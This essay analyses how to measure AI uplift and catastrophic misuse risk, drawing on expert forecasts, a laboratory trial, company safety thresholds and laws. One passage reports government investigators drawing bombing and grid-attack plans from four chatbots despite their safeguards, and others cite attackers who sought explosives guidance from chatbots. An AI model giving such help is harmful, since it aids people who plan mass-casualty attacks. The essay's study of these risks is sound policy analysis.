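The survey's median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The estimate fell back to 0.4% if, in addition, leading models were proprietary, AI companies made their safeguards hard to bypass, and the law required companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders. This is the most encouraging result in the study. However, open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove, are now only months behind the best closed ones, so the conditions for the 0.4% forecast are some way from being met.

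### Forecasts tested by the laboratory trial

The second survey's forecasts could be checked against a result, which is rare. Before anyone knew the results of the Active Site trial, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare their median forecasts with the actual number in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

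| | Internet alone | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest in both columns and the virologists were furthest off, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for beginners. The groups were so small that none of the differences was statistically significant, though the ranking held in more than three-quarters of the random resamples that Parry and colleagues drew from the data.

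The ranking of the forecasters also depends on whether they are judged on the success rates they predicted or on the ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it, which is what most people mean by uplift. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of a third. The actual ratio was 0.79. The virologists badly overestimated how often novices would succeed, but their ratio was closer to the actual one than the superforecasters' was.

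Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the trial's result and forecast the epidemic risk for 2028 again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

A small change was reasonable because the trial had not ruled out a doubling of the novices' success rate. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because developers have since released models specialised in biology.

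Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the risk if a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. This fivefold uplift raised the median risk estimate only from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

One reason for the weak response is that beginners account for little of the baseline risk, as in Righetti's model, where most of it comes from trained biologists. Another is that "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, which don't depend on whether a novice can follow a chatbot's advice. If accidents make up half of the 0.3% and stay constant, the risk of a deliberate epidemic rises from 0.15% to 0.55%, almost fourfold. Nobody asked the respondents to separate accidents from deliberate epidemics, so a modest change in their total could hide a large change in misuse.

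Including accidents also makes the base rate uncertain. If a laboratory accident caused Covid-19, the past fifty years contain at least one such epidemic, which suggests a rate of about 2% a year. If Covid-19 had a natural origin, it doesn't count. The 2022 tournament counted disputed outbreaks as fractions, so one with a 30% chance of having come from a laboratory would count as 0.3 of an event. Counting Covid-19 as 0.3 of an event would give a rate of 0.6% a year, twice the median forecast, before considering terrorism or AI.

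Most respondents did not expect the fivefold uplift. The median forecast was that novices with AI would have a 7% success rate in a 2026 repeat and an 11% success rate in a 2030 repeat. These forecasts could be too low, because many failures in the cloning task came from bad advice that newer models no longer give.

### The spread behind a median

The forecasts behind the median of 0.3% varied widely. In the second survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. Their answers were much closer together after the trial, but they had also seen one another's forecasts, so the convergence may not mean that they had become more accurate.

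The choice of average matters when answers differ so much. Suppose five equally credible people estimate the risk at 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. Their median is 0.3% and their mean is 1.3%. The mean is again the right average for calculating expected deaths, provided that each of the five is equally likely to be right. The median is safer if the extreme answers are likely to be careless. Published summaries usually give only the median, so readers cannot choose between the two.

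Forecasts can also conflict with one another. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists' median forecast was that states and terrorists would carry out no biological attacks that killed 100,000 people by 2050. Yet they gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, by the same date. Accidents could explain part of the gap, and so could a forecaster's belief that zero such attacks was the most likely number. Williams suggests that the specialists may not have connected their view of the total risk with their views of the separate routes to it.

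### Earlier forecasts and what happened

*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, published by the American senator Richard Lugar (2005), reports the views of 85 national security specialists. Their median estimate of the probability of a major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths in the next ten years was 20%, and their average was 32.6%. For a chemical attack, the median was 15% and the average was 30.5%. Lugar thought the combined risk of a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological attack over the decade might be as high as 70%.

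In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) re-examined the survey at Johns Hopkins University. None of the attacks it covered had occurred, and they judged the experts' predictive ability to be poor.

The absence of attacks doesn't by itself justify so harsh a verdict. A 20% forecast leaves an 80% chance of no attack, and even if the Lugar survey's 70% estimate had been exactly right, there would have been a 30% chance of a decade without one. Nearly two decades without an attack are stronger evidence. If the same risk had continued, the chance of no attack in two full decades would have been about 9%, so the experts were probably too pessimistic, but one survey can't show by how much.

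The pattern of answers is a stronger reason to doubt the forecasts. On several questions, answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The type of weapon and the length of the period together explained only 8% of the variation, so the rest came from differences between respondents or from chance. Many respondents seem to have chosen 50%, which people often use to mean "I don't know". Answers from 50% to 59% made up 12% of the total, about three times as many as in the ranges on either side. The median for a chemical attack was 15% over both five and ten years, which would mean that the second five years added no risk.

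Lugar had warned that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll". Booker and colleagues found 119 later documents that cited it, only 14 of which criticised its methods or results. The newer surveys are better designed because they include people with a forecasting record and ask for conditional estimates, but they are just as easy to quote without the spread of estimates.

Matt Clancy (2023) describes another test in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. In a 2014 report, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances that various groups would attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. The sum of their estimates implies 1.23 attacks at the low end, 2.75 at the midpoint and 5.4 at the high end, compared with apparently one actual attack.

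Clancy takes this as a slight reason to trust lower forecasts. If attacks occur independently, the chance of seeing one or none is about 24% when 2.75 are expected and 3% when 5.4 are. The result is therefore strong evidence against the high estimates but hardly any evidence against the middle ones. It also covers attacks of any size, so it is of little use for estimating the share that would become catastrophes.

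Clancy's other evidence is that some people seem to be pessimistic about everything. In the 2022 tournament, the third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid strike or a huge volcanic eruption, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least worried third gave 0.01%. Worry about AI shouldn't affect estimates of natural disasters, so the gap suggests a more general pessimism. Clancy suspects that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe, and that superforecasters more often have their errors corrected by events. Williams is more cautious, because superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions and nobody knows whether the skill carries over to events decades away.

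### Whether governments should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of human extinction caused by AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events or a reliable theory, as scientists can for asteroid strikes. In their view, neither exists for extinction caused by AI, so the forecasts are guesses, and a government should give people a better reason than a guess for restricting their freedom. They do not object to companies or other private decision makers using the forecasts.

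Part of this objection is weaker for misuse. Terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons, pandemics have happened many times, and analysts can describe the steps of an attack and measure some of them. Forecasters who disagree can at least say whether they differ on how many people want to attack or on how many are able to.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never reports less than 1%, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the accurate forecaster had the better score. A good track record on elections therefore doesn't show that someone can tell 0.3% from 0.03%. About a thousand independent events, each forecast at 0.3%, would all have to fail to happen before that figure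 looked clearly too high.

They also argue, less convincingly, that scoring rules encourage exaggeration, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Under the rule they discuss, forecasters do best by reporting the average of the probabilities that seem plausible to them. That average can be well above the value a forecaster thinks most likely, but it is the right number for calculating expected harm.

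The unreliability matters more for some decisions than for others. If screening DNA orders costs little, it is worth doing whether the risk is 0.3% or 1%, and the experts' belief that safeguards would cut the risk by about two-thirds doesn't depend on an exact starting level. A legal limit on total risk, however, requires a reliable estimate of that level. If a law allowed a risk of one in 10,000 a year, the lowest quarter of respondents in the second survey would put the risk at half the limit or less, and the highest quarter would put it at a hundred times the limit or more. A regulator could therefore find a qualified forecaster to support the conclusion that the risk is within the limit or that it is far above it.

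## Which quantity company policies and laws use

AI companies first test whether a model gives attackers enough uplift to require stronger safeguards. They then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, usually in words rather than numbers. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first test an enabling capability threshold and the second an acceptable deployment threshold. Laws in California and Europe mostly require companies to write down such tests and follow them. None of the main policies and laws on AI misuse sets a numerical limit on the total risk of a catastrophe.

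### How companies word their thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, one for helping people with little training and one for helping experts make something new.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could do with it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | The tools of 2021 |
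| OpenAI, Critical | Experts | Develop a highly dangerous new threat | No stated baseline |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it | No stated baseline |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team | Design and use a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |

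A model also reaches OpenAI's Critical level if, once connected to equipment, it can make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the well-funded team as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. There are perhaps hundreds of specialists whom the model would have to replace, and the weapon would have to be able to cause an event at least as bad as Covid-19.

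These thresholds correspond to Sandbrink's distinction between widening access and raising the ceiling of harm. They concern uplift, because they specify what a person could do with the model, not how many people would try. The two stated baselines are fixed, so a rival's release doesn't change them. But they are two years apart, so GPT-4's help counts as uplift against OpenAI's baseline but not Anthropic's.

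OpenAI also uses the tools available in 2021 as a baseline for deciding which dangers its framework should cover. A danger has to be "net new", which means that those tools, without frontier AI, could not produce the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or for that attacker. Because of the last condition, a danger can be net new even if the weapon already exists, as when AI would enable a novice to make a nerve agent.

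The Frontier Model Forum found in 2025 that Microsoft's and Amazon's baselines changed with the tools already available. Amazon's 2025 threshold was help that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework was the most explicit about risk. It set its threshold at uplift to attackers with low to medium resources that resulted in additional expected harm at a severe scale.

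Expected harm includes probability, so Google DeepMind's wording describes marginal risk. To apply it literally, the company would have to estimate, as Righetti did, how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed.

OpenAI's planned revision of its framework may change this wording. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company thinks the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons in May to more closely match the danger it had in mind.

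### What counts as acceptable afterwards

Before releasing a model that reaches the High capability threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It doesn't specify what probability of such harm would be acceptable.

Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers "will not become significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing a model. This is a test of marginal risk because it concerns an increase in likelihood, but it also has no numerical threshold.

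Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision made such arguments more important. The earlier policy tied each capability threshold to a fixed set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic now says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will be enough. It therefore asks for an argument that the risk is low, and concedes that developers may differ on what makes a good argument. It would prefer that outside bodies judge these arguments.

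The revision also ended a commitment to keep the absolute risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. In its place, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards, for each threat model and overall, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The public learns more from this than from a statement that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold. But a high estimate doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop unless it has a clear lead or its competitors have also made strong safety commitments.

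Anthropic uses "absolute" in a narrower sense than total risk. Suppose the annual risk of a catastrophe is 10 in 10,000 without AI, and would be 12 in 10,000 with only Anthropic's models, 12.8 with only rivals' models, and 13 with both.

| Quantity | Risk per year, in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Total risk from all causes | 13 |
| Risk added by the whole AI industry | 3 |
| Risk Anthropic's models would add if there were no others | 2 |
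| Risk Anthropic's models add to the existing models | 0.2 |

Anthropic seems to mean the 2 when it refers to the absolute risk of its own models, and the 3 when it refers to the absolute risk from the industry. It uses the term marginal risk analysis for an argument based on the 0.2. All three numbers are marginal risks in the ordinary sense, measured against different baselines. The 13 doesn't appear in a Risk Report, although spending on general defences depends on it.

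### How many deaths make a catastrophe

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. One way a model can do so is by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

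New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the figure at 100 people. It also prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm, so whether a risk was acceptable would have been a legal question. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

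| Definition | People | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| "Catastrophic" in Britain's National Risk Register | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

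The choice of definition affects every later estimate. Attacks that kill 50 people are more common than attacks that kill thousands, so both the baseline risk and the risk with AI are higher under the Californian definition. Known chemical agents are clearly lethal enough to kill 50 people, so the argument that attackers don't need AI to design a weapon is strongest at that threshold.

The definitions have had less influence on the capability tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules, covers incidents with more than 50 deaths, but its second and third tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the older framework almost word for word. OpenAI therefore uses the same capability tests for a catastrophe of 50 deaths as for one of thousands, which suggests that the thresholds did not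 come from a calculation of risk.

### The exemption for public information

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly capable AI model. The law therefore uses a pre-AI baseline. A developer can cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that its model's answer adds nothing. The competitor clauses in the companies' policies allow almost exactly the comparison with rivals that SB 53 rules out.

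The exemption clearly covers a model that repeats an encyclopaedia article. It is harder to apply to a model that collects facts from dozens of papers, puts them in order and explains them to someone who could not have understood the originals. Each fact is public, but the explanation may not exist anywhere else. The exemption would apply if a court compared the facts one by one, but probably not if it compared the whole answer with what was already available. The word "form" supports the second reading, because facts scattered across journals are in a quite different form from a single clear answer.

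The difference could be large. Suppose a task requires 20 published facts, and a novice has a 90% chance of finding and understanding each one. The chance of getting all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If a model raises the chance for each fact to 99%, the chance of getting all 20 rises to about 82%. Someone checking the facts individually would find nothing secret and only a small improvement in each, but the novice is almost seven times as likely to get all 20.

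A model can help in ways that don't resemble published information. It can work out why a particular person's experiment failed, which is a question nobody has asked before, or it can take actions such as operating software or ordering supplies. The exemption probably covers neither kind of help, although both could matter more to an attacker than any document.

The baseline could also change. If someone posts a chatbot's explanation on a website, a developer might argue that the website now counts as a public source other than a foundation model. The more AI-written text there is online, the harder it becomes to tell what was accessible without AI.

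OpenAI's tiers handle the problem of scattered facts somewhat better. The lowest tier includes gathering public information within a single field and giving general information that only an expert could use. The next tier includes accurate, detailed help that a non-specialist would struggle to get from the open internet or manuals. That test depends on what the person could have obtained in practice, which is closer to uplift than whether a source exists. In the Active Site trial, most novices with AI never started the lab work for the cloning task with the right materials and method, even though the necessary information was public.

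### Acceptable risk in Europe

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring an estimate of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) notes that the act requires measures for the most capable general-purpose models to be proportionate to the risks, taking account of their severity and probability. The act identifies those models by the amount of computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. Computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using it only to decide which models need a closer look.

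Developers can follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the act, but the Code leaves them to define how much risk is acceptable. A sample framework that METR (2025) wrote in the Code's terms sorts each risk into tiers based on model capabilities and lists the safeguards for each tier. The developer then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.

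OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of biological and chemical harm under its European framework, and won't release a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but it doesn't publish a figure for those levels. It adds a safety margin by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out. This protects against underestimating the model's abilities but not the number of people who want to misuse it.

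CSIS describes NIST's draft guidance in the United States as a marginal-risk approach. The guidance is voluntary. Neither NIST nor the European Code sets a numerical limit on the risk.

### Limits for reactors, aircraft and trains

Other industries do have such numbers. British nuclear regulation has a limit of 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and a lower level of 1 in a million, below which the risk of death to a member of the public is broadly acceptable. Between the two, British safety law generally expects operators to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This is the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle.

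American aviation guidance sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. In a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, a failure at that rate would happen about once every 20 years. Because the limit is per flight-hour, doubling the hours flown doubles the expected number of failures without breaking the limit. AI has no agreed unit for such a limit. If 30 models each added 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, each might meet a per-model limit, even though together they would add about 30 in 10,000.

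Limits are also simpler to set for reactors and aircraft than for AI misuse. A reactor that is never built can't have an accident, so the baseline risk is zero and the marginal risk of building it equals the absolute risk of an accident there. The baseline risk of a biological attack is above zero because people can attempt one without AI. Anyone who applies a limit from the nuclear industry to AI misuse therefore has to decide whether it covers the total risk or the increase.

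A limit on total risk would be an odd rule for releasing models. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and the risk without AI is already 10 in 10,000. The rule would forbid every release, including a model that helped defenders so much that the risk fell to 9 in 10,000. If the risk without AI were very low, the rule would permit a model that made an attack 50 times as likely, provided the total stayed under the limit. A limit on total risk is more useful for deciding when a government must strengthen its defences.

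GAMAB, a European transport rule, requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones, so it can be applied without estimating how much risk society will tolerate. R1 must be no greater than R0, which means the marginal risk must be zero or less. Most AI policies are looser because they permit increases that aren't significant. If ten releases each raised the risk by 10%, the first would fail under GAMAB.

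But a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model is added to those already in use. Two equally dangerous models can be much more dangerous together if each is good at a different part of an attack. To have the same effect as in transport, the rule would have to compare the world with the new model to the world without it, not just the new model to the last one.

### Using risk limits to set capability thresholds

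Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise between testing capabilities and limiting risk. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then model how AI capabilities could lead to harm, and use the model to find the capabilities at which the risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. Those capabilities become the thresholds the company tests for. American nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to decide what equipment a plant must have.

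In the proposal's example, AI must not add more than a stated number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Because this limit applies to an increase, the proposal can work with marginal risk, which suits a decision about releasing a model.

Righetti's central estimates illustrate how the calculation might work for biology. Suppose AI is allowed to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, and that it helps only STEM graduates. In his model, each extra percentage point in their laboratory success rate adds about 0.03 points to the risk. The capability threshold would therefore be a rise of about 3 points in their success rate, from 1% to roughly 4%.

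The rise needed to reach the limit depends heavily on willingness to attack, which Righetti can estimate only to within a factor of about ten either way. If STEM graduates are ten times as willing as he thinks, a rise of 0.3 percentage points reaches the limit, and if they are a tenth as willing, it takes 32 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting his central figure, a rise from 1% to 4.2%, a trial would need nearly 400 people in each group, about five times as many as in the Active Site trial.

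The main reason developers give for not using risk estimates directly is that the risk is hard to estimate reliably. The Frontier Model Forum points out that nuclear engineers can often base their numbers on how frequently components have failed, while estimates for AI mostly come from consulting experts. AI also has far more uses than a reactor, and unlike faulty components, people who misuse it adapt to get around safeguards.

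Koessler and colleagues agree that the estimates are too unreliable to decide a release on their own, and add that a strict risk limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. They want risk limits to inform capability thresholds and perhaps individual decisions, with more weight as the estimates improve. The uncertainty remains, since a bad estimate of willingness leads to a bad capability threshold. But this approach moves the argument over acceptable risk to a time before the company has a finished model to sell, when it is less tempted to accept whatever risk the model poses.

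It would also make different thresholds comparable. A company that sets its biological and cyber thresholds separately may unknowingly accept far more expected harm from one than from the other. A common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, would let it check. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to choose the limit, because choosing it involves weighing the benefits of AI for some people against the risk of death for others.

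## How people argue about uplift and risk in policy debate

Few people in the public debate about AI misuse give figures for R0 or R1, the risks without and with an AI system. Most argue directly from an experimental trial, a criminal case or a hypothetical disaster to what governments should do. Many confuse marginal risk with absolute risk, because the word "risk" covers both.

### Two sound inferences and two unsound ones

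Since R0 can't be below zero, the marginal risk, R1 − R0, can't be larger than the absolute risk, R1. So a low absolute risk implies a low marginal risk, and a high marginal risk implies a high absolute risk. Neither inference works in reverse, because when R0 is high, the absolute risk can be high while the marginal risk is low.

| Inference | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| The total risk is small, so AI adds little | Yes |
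| AI adds a lot of risk, so the total is large | Yes |
| AI adds little risk, so the total is small | No, because R0 may be large |
| The total risk is large, so AI adds a lot | No, because R0 may be nearly all of it |

Sceptics tend to argue that the risk is small because the uplift is small. In January 2024 an American commission on biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon, because they offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet. This conclusion was carefully limited to marginal risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites it in support of its own review, but the paper's summary is looser. It describes current models as ones that "do not pose an immediate risk", which a reader could easily take to mean that the danger is low.

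The argument works if R0 is small as well, and Peppin and colleagues offer some support for that. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials to make a harmful biological agent. But this number is weaker evidence for a small R0 than it seems. If those people were as willing to attack as Righetti thinks biologists with doctorates are (0.3 per million a year), they would make 0.009 attacks a year. That is slightly more than the 0.0077 in Righetti's baseline, for which his median estimate is 2,000 deaths a year.

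People could agree completely about uplift and still disagree widely about the total risk. Suppose everyone accepts that AI raises the yearly risk by at most half. Someone who puts R0 at 0.005% would then put R1 at no more than 0.0075%, while someone who puts R0 at 1% would put R1 as high as 1.5%. Expert forecasts of epidemics differ by about that much.

People who are worried about AI more often assume that because the risk is large, AI's contribution to it must be large too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence agencies' judgement that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic reasonably uses this judgement to show that some sophisticated people would hide their purpose from an AI company, but it isn't evidence of how much Claude would add to such a programme. A state with its own laboratories and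 staff may need less help than anyone else.

A similar argument is sound, because a given percentage increase in risk leads to more deaths when the baseline risk, R0, is high. Someone who thinks the world is already dangerous has good reason to worry about even a small uplift, but still has to find out how large the uplift is.

### When an attacker has used a chatbot

Other arguments start from real attacks and infer from the attacker's use of AI that it made the attack possible, or at least worse. *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, makes this inference openly. It calls the role of AI "pivotal" because the chatbots provided information that facilitated the harm. By that standard, a map or a mobile phone would also be pivotal in most attacks.

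The case for studying real incidents is stronger than this entry suggests. Researchers can't run controlled trials on terrorists, so real incidents are the only direct evidence about the people who matter most. Someone can also be to blame for a harm that would have happened without them, as in Parfit's example of two people who shoot a victim at the same time, when either shot alone would have killed. But estimating marginal risk requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI.

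Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, cite the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists typically adopt technologies that are cheap, simple and easy to buy. The man who attacked New Year crowds in New Orleans in 2025 had scouted the area with smart glasses, but he killed people with a truck. Popular tools will therefore turn up in many plots whether or not they help. If 40% of would-be attackers used chatbots for everyday tasks, about 40% of plots would involve AI even if it contributed nothing, and that share would rise as chatbots spread.

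ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites two attacks as proof that the problem is real. The man behind the Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives. He was a serving special forces soldier, so he probably had other ways to learn. In Finland that May, a 16-year-old stabbed three classmates after spending months with a chatbot refining a manifesto and a plan. He didn't need a chatbot to use a knife, but the most worrying possibility is that months of conversation hardened his resolve. A comparison with search engines would miss that effect, and no uplift trial measures increases in willingness.

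### Four chatbots, four attack plans

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tried to get attack plans out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two produced information for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two for attacks on the electricity grid, each in less than 12 hours. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, the information "wasn't new", but the chatbots turned it into workable plans in hours "rather than weeks or months". ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that the investigators tested each chatbot once and consulted the commander of a bomb squad about the results.

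The only comparison in GAO's summary is "weeks or months." The summary doesn't describe a second team doing the same planning with a search engine. The time saved could still be important. Suppose a plot takes six weeks to plan and ten to prepare, and AI cuts the planning to a day, so the whole plot takes about ten weeks instead of 16. AI would change the outcome for people who would have given up or been caught in the extra six weeks. It would make no difference for people who quit within ten weeks, and little for those who would have finished anyway. Without knowing how many plots fail in those extra six weeks, nobody can turn the time saved into a change in risk.

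GAO's evidence about safeguards is stronger. The safeguards on all four chatbots responded to the requests, but the investigators still got what they wanted every time. If the four runs count as a single experiment, four successes out of four are reasonably compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%, so testers with that much skill and patience would probably succeed at least half the time. This evidence doesn't need a comparison with search, because a company that relies on its model to refuse such requests has a problem if the model complies. All four companies told GAO that they had since improved their safeguards.

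A GAO official, Kevin Walsh, went further and told reporters that misuse of AI was "a growing risk to our nation". The risk may well be growing, but one round of tests in one spring can't show that. Representative August Pfluger has asked GAO to review how extremists' use of AI "has changed their ability" to carry out terrorism, which is a question about uplift. GAO had accepted the request but was still waiting for staff to start work when MeriTalk's *Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe* appeared.

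### Anthropic's five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse of Claude from hacking to fake dating apps. Its section on hacking defines uplift as how much more harm was done with AI than without it. Anthropic estimates uplift in only one of the five biology cases.

| Subject of the research | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the requests for help with a grant application, but later helped edit research documents |
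| Bird flu | Helped with data analysis and study design over several weeks |
| Relatives of the smallpox virus | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue of toxins and software for designing new variants, with medicines as the stated aim |
| Various toxins | Helped redesign toxins by computer and write progress reports |

Anthropic estimated how much Claude had helped only in the bird flu case, where it judged that Claude had given "primarily clerical assistance", partly because the researcher could use only its weakest models. None of the five cases includes a comparison with what the scientists could have done using search engines, colleagues or another company's model. At least the users in the first case had that last option, because their platform also offered a competitor's model. Spending only an hour on the grant application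 may have saved a lot of time, but paperwork is not what has stopped past weapons programmes. The research proposed in the application also included weakening a virus by removing one of its genes.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic did not say. Anthropic described the people involved as working scientists, did not assert that they meant harm, and did not take the cases as a sign that an attack aided by Claude was imminent. The cases are therefore weaker evidence that anyone wants new weapons than they first seemed.

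Anthropic's cases are better evidence about who is interested in the technology. Scientists with links to states of concern, whose research could help a weapons programme, hid who they were to use American AI. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this without the company's records. But Anthropic picked its most notable cases. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

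### Counting plots that involved AI

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) analyses twelve. Eleven plots in 22 months is one every two months, and the true rate is probably higher because police don't always disclose how a suspect prepared.

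ICCT chose these plots because the attackers had used AI, and set out to compare them with experts' predictions about how terrorists would use it. This is a good way to check the predictions, but estimating uplift would require comparing the plots with others from the same years that didn't involve AI, to see which got further or did more harm.

Even comparing the success rates of plots with and without AI could mislead. Suppose novices all use AI, which raises their success rate from 5% to 10%, while trained attackers succeed 30% of the time without it. Plots with AI would then succeed a third as often as plots without it, even though AI had doubled the novices' chances. If the most capable attackers used AI most, the comparison could instead make AI look more helpful than it was.

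Interviews avoid some of this, because users can compare working with AI to how they worked before. ICCT cites research at Cambridge in which Boko Haram militants said they used chatbots "a lot", including to make their explosives more powerful. A militant's account of what changed is better evidence of AI's contribution than a chatbot found on a suspect's phone, although people can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

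### Who has to prove what

Peppin and colleagues found very little evidence on AI and biological risk when they reviewed it in December 2024. In one early study, students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic, and the researchers concluded that AI would make the most dangerous pathogens "widely accessible". The study had no comparison group using only the internet. Later studies included one and found no significant uplift. Peppin and colleagues quoted Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They wanted policy to focus on developing precise threat models and rigorous tests, and to focus more on specialised biological models than on general chatbots.

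Their position has considerable merit, because a government that acts on alarming demonstrations may restrict the wrong models and miss the ones it should restrict. Peppin and colleagues also warned that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the danger based on their findings.

Anthropic now restricts some uses of its models without first requiring proof of uplift. Its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were far from being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. For today's models, it says, "we cannot make that same assurance", so it has restricted a wide range of biological questions on its recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5. The main reason for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the evidence, since they can test a model without its safeguards and see how people use it. They also earn the money from releasing it.

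When evidence is weak, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. In the Active Site laboratory trial, the 95% interval for the effect of AI on novices' success at a typical task ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times the rate without it. Because that interval includes both 1 and 2, a regulator could not use it to show that AI helps, and a developer could not use it to show that AI doesn't double the success rate. The same trial would therefore lead to release if the regulator had the burden of proof, and to restriction if the developer had it.

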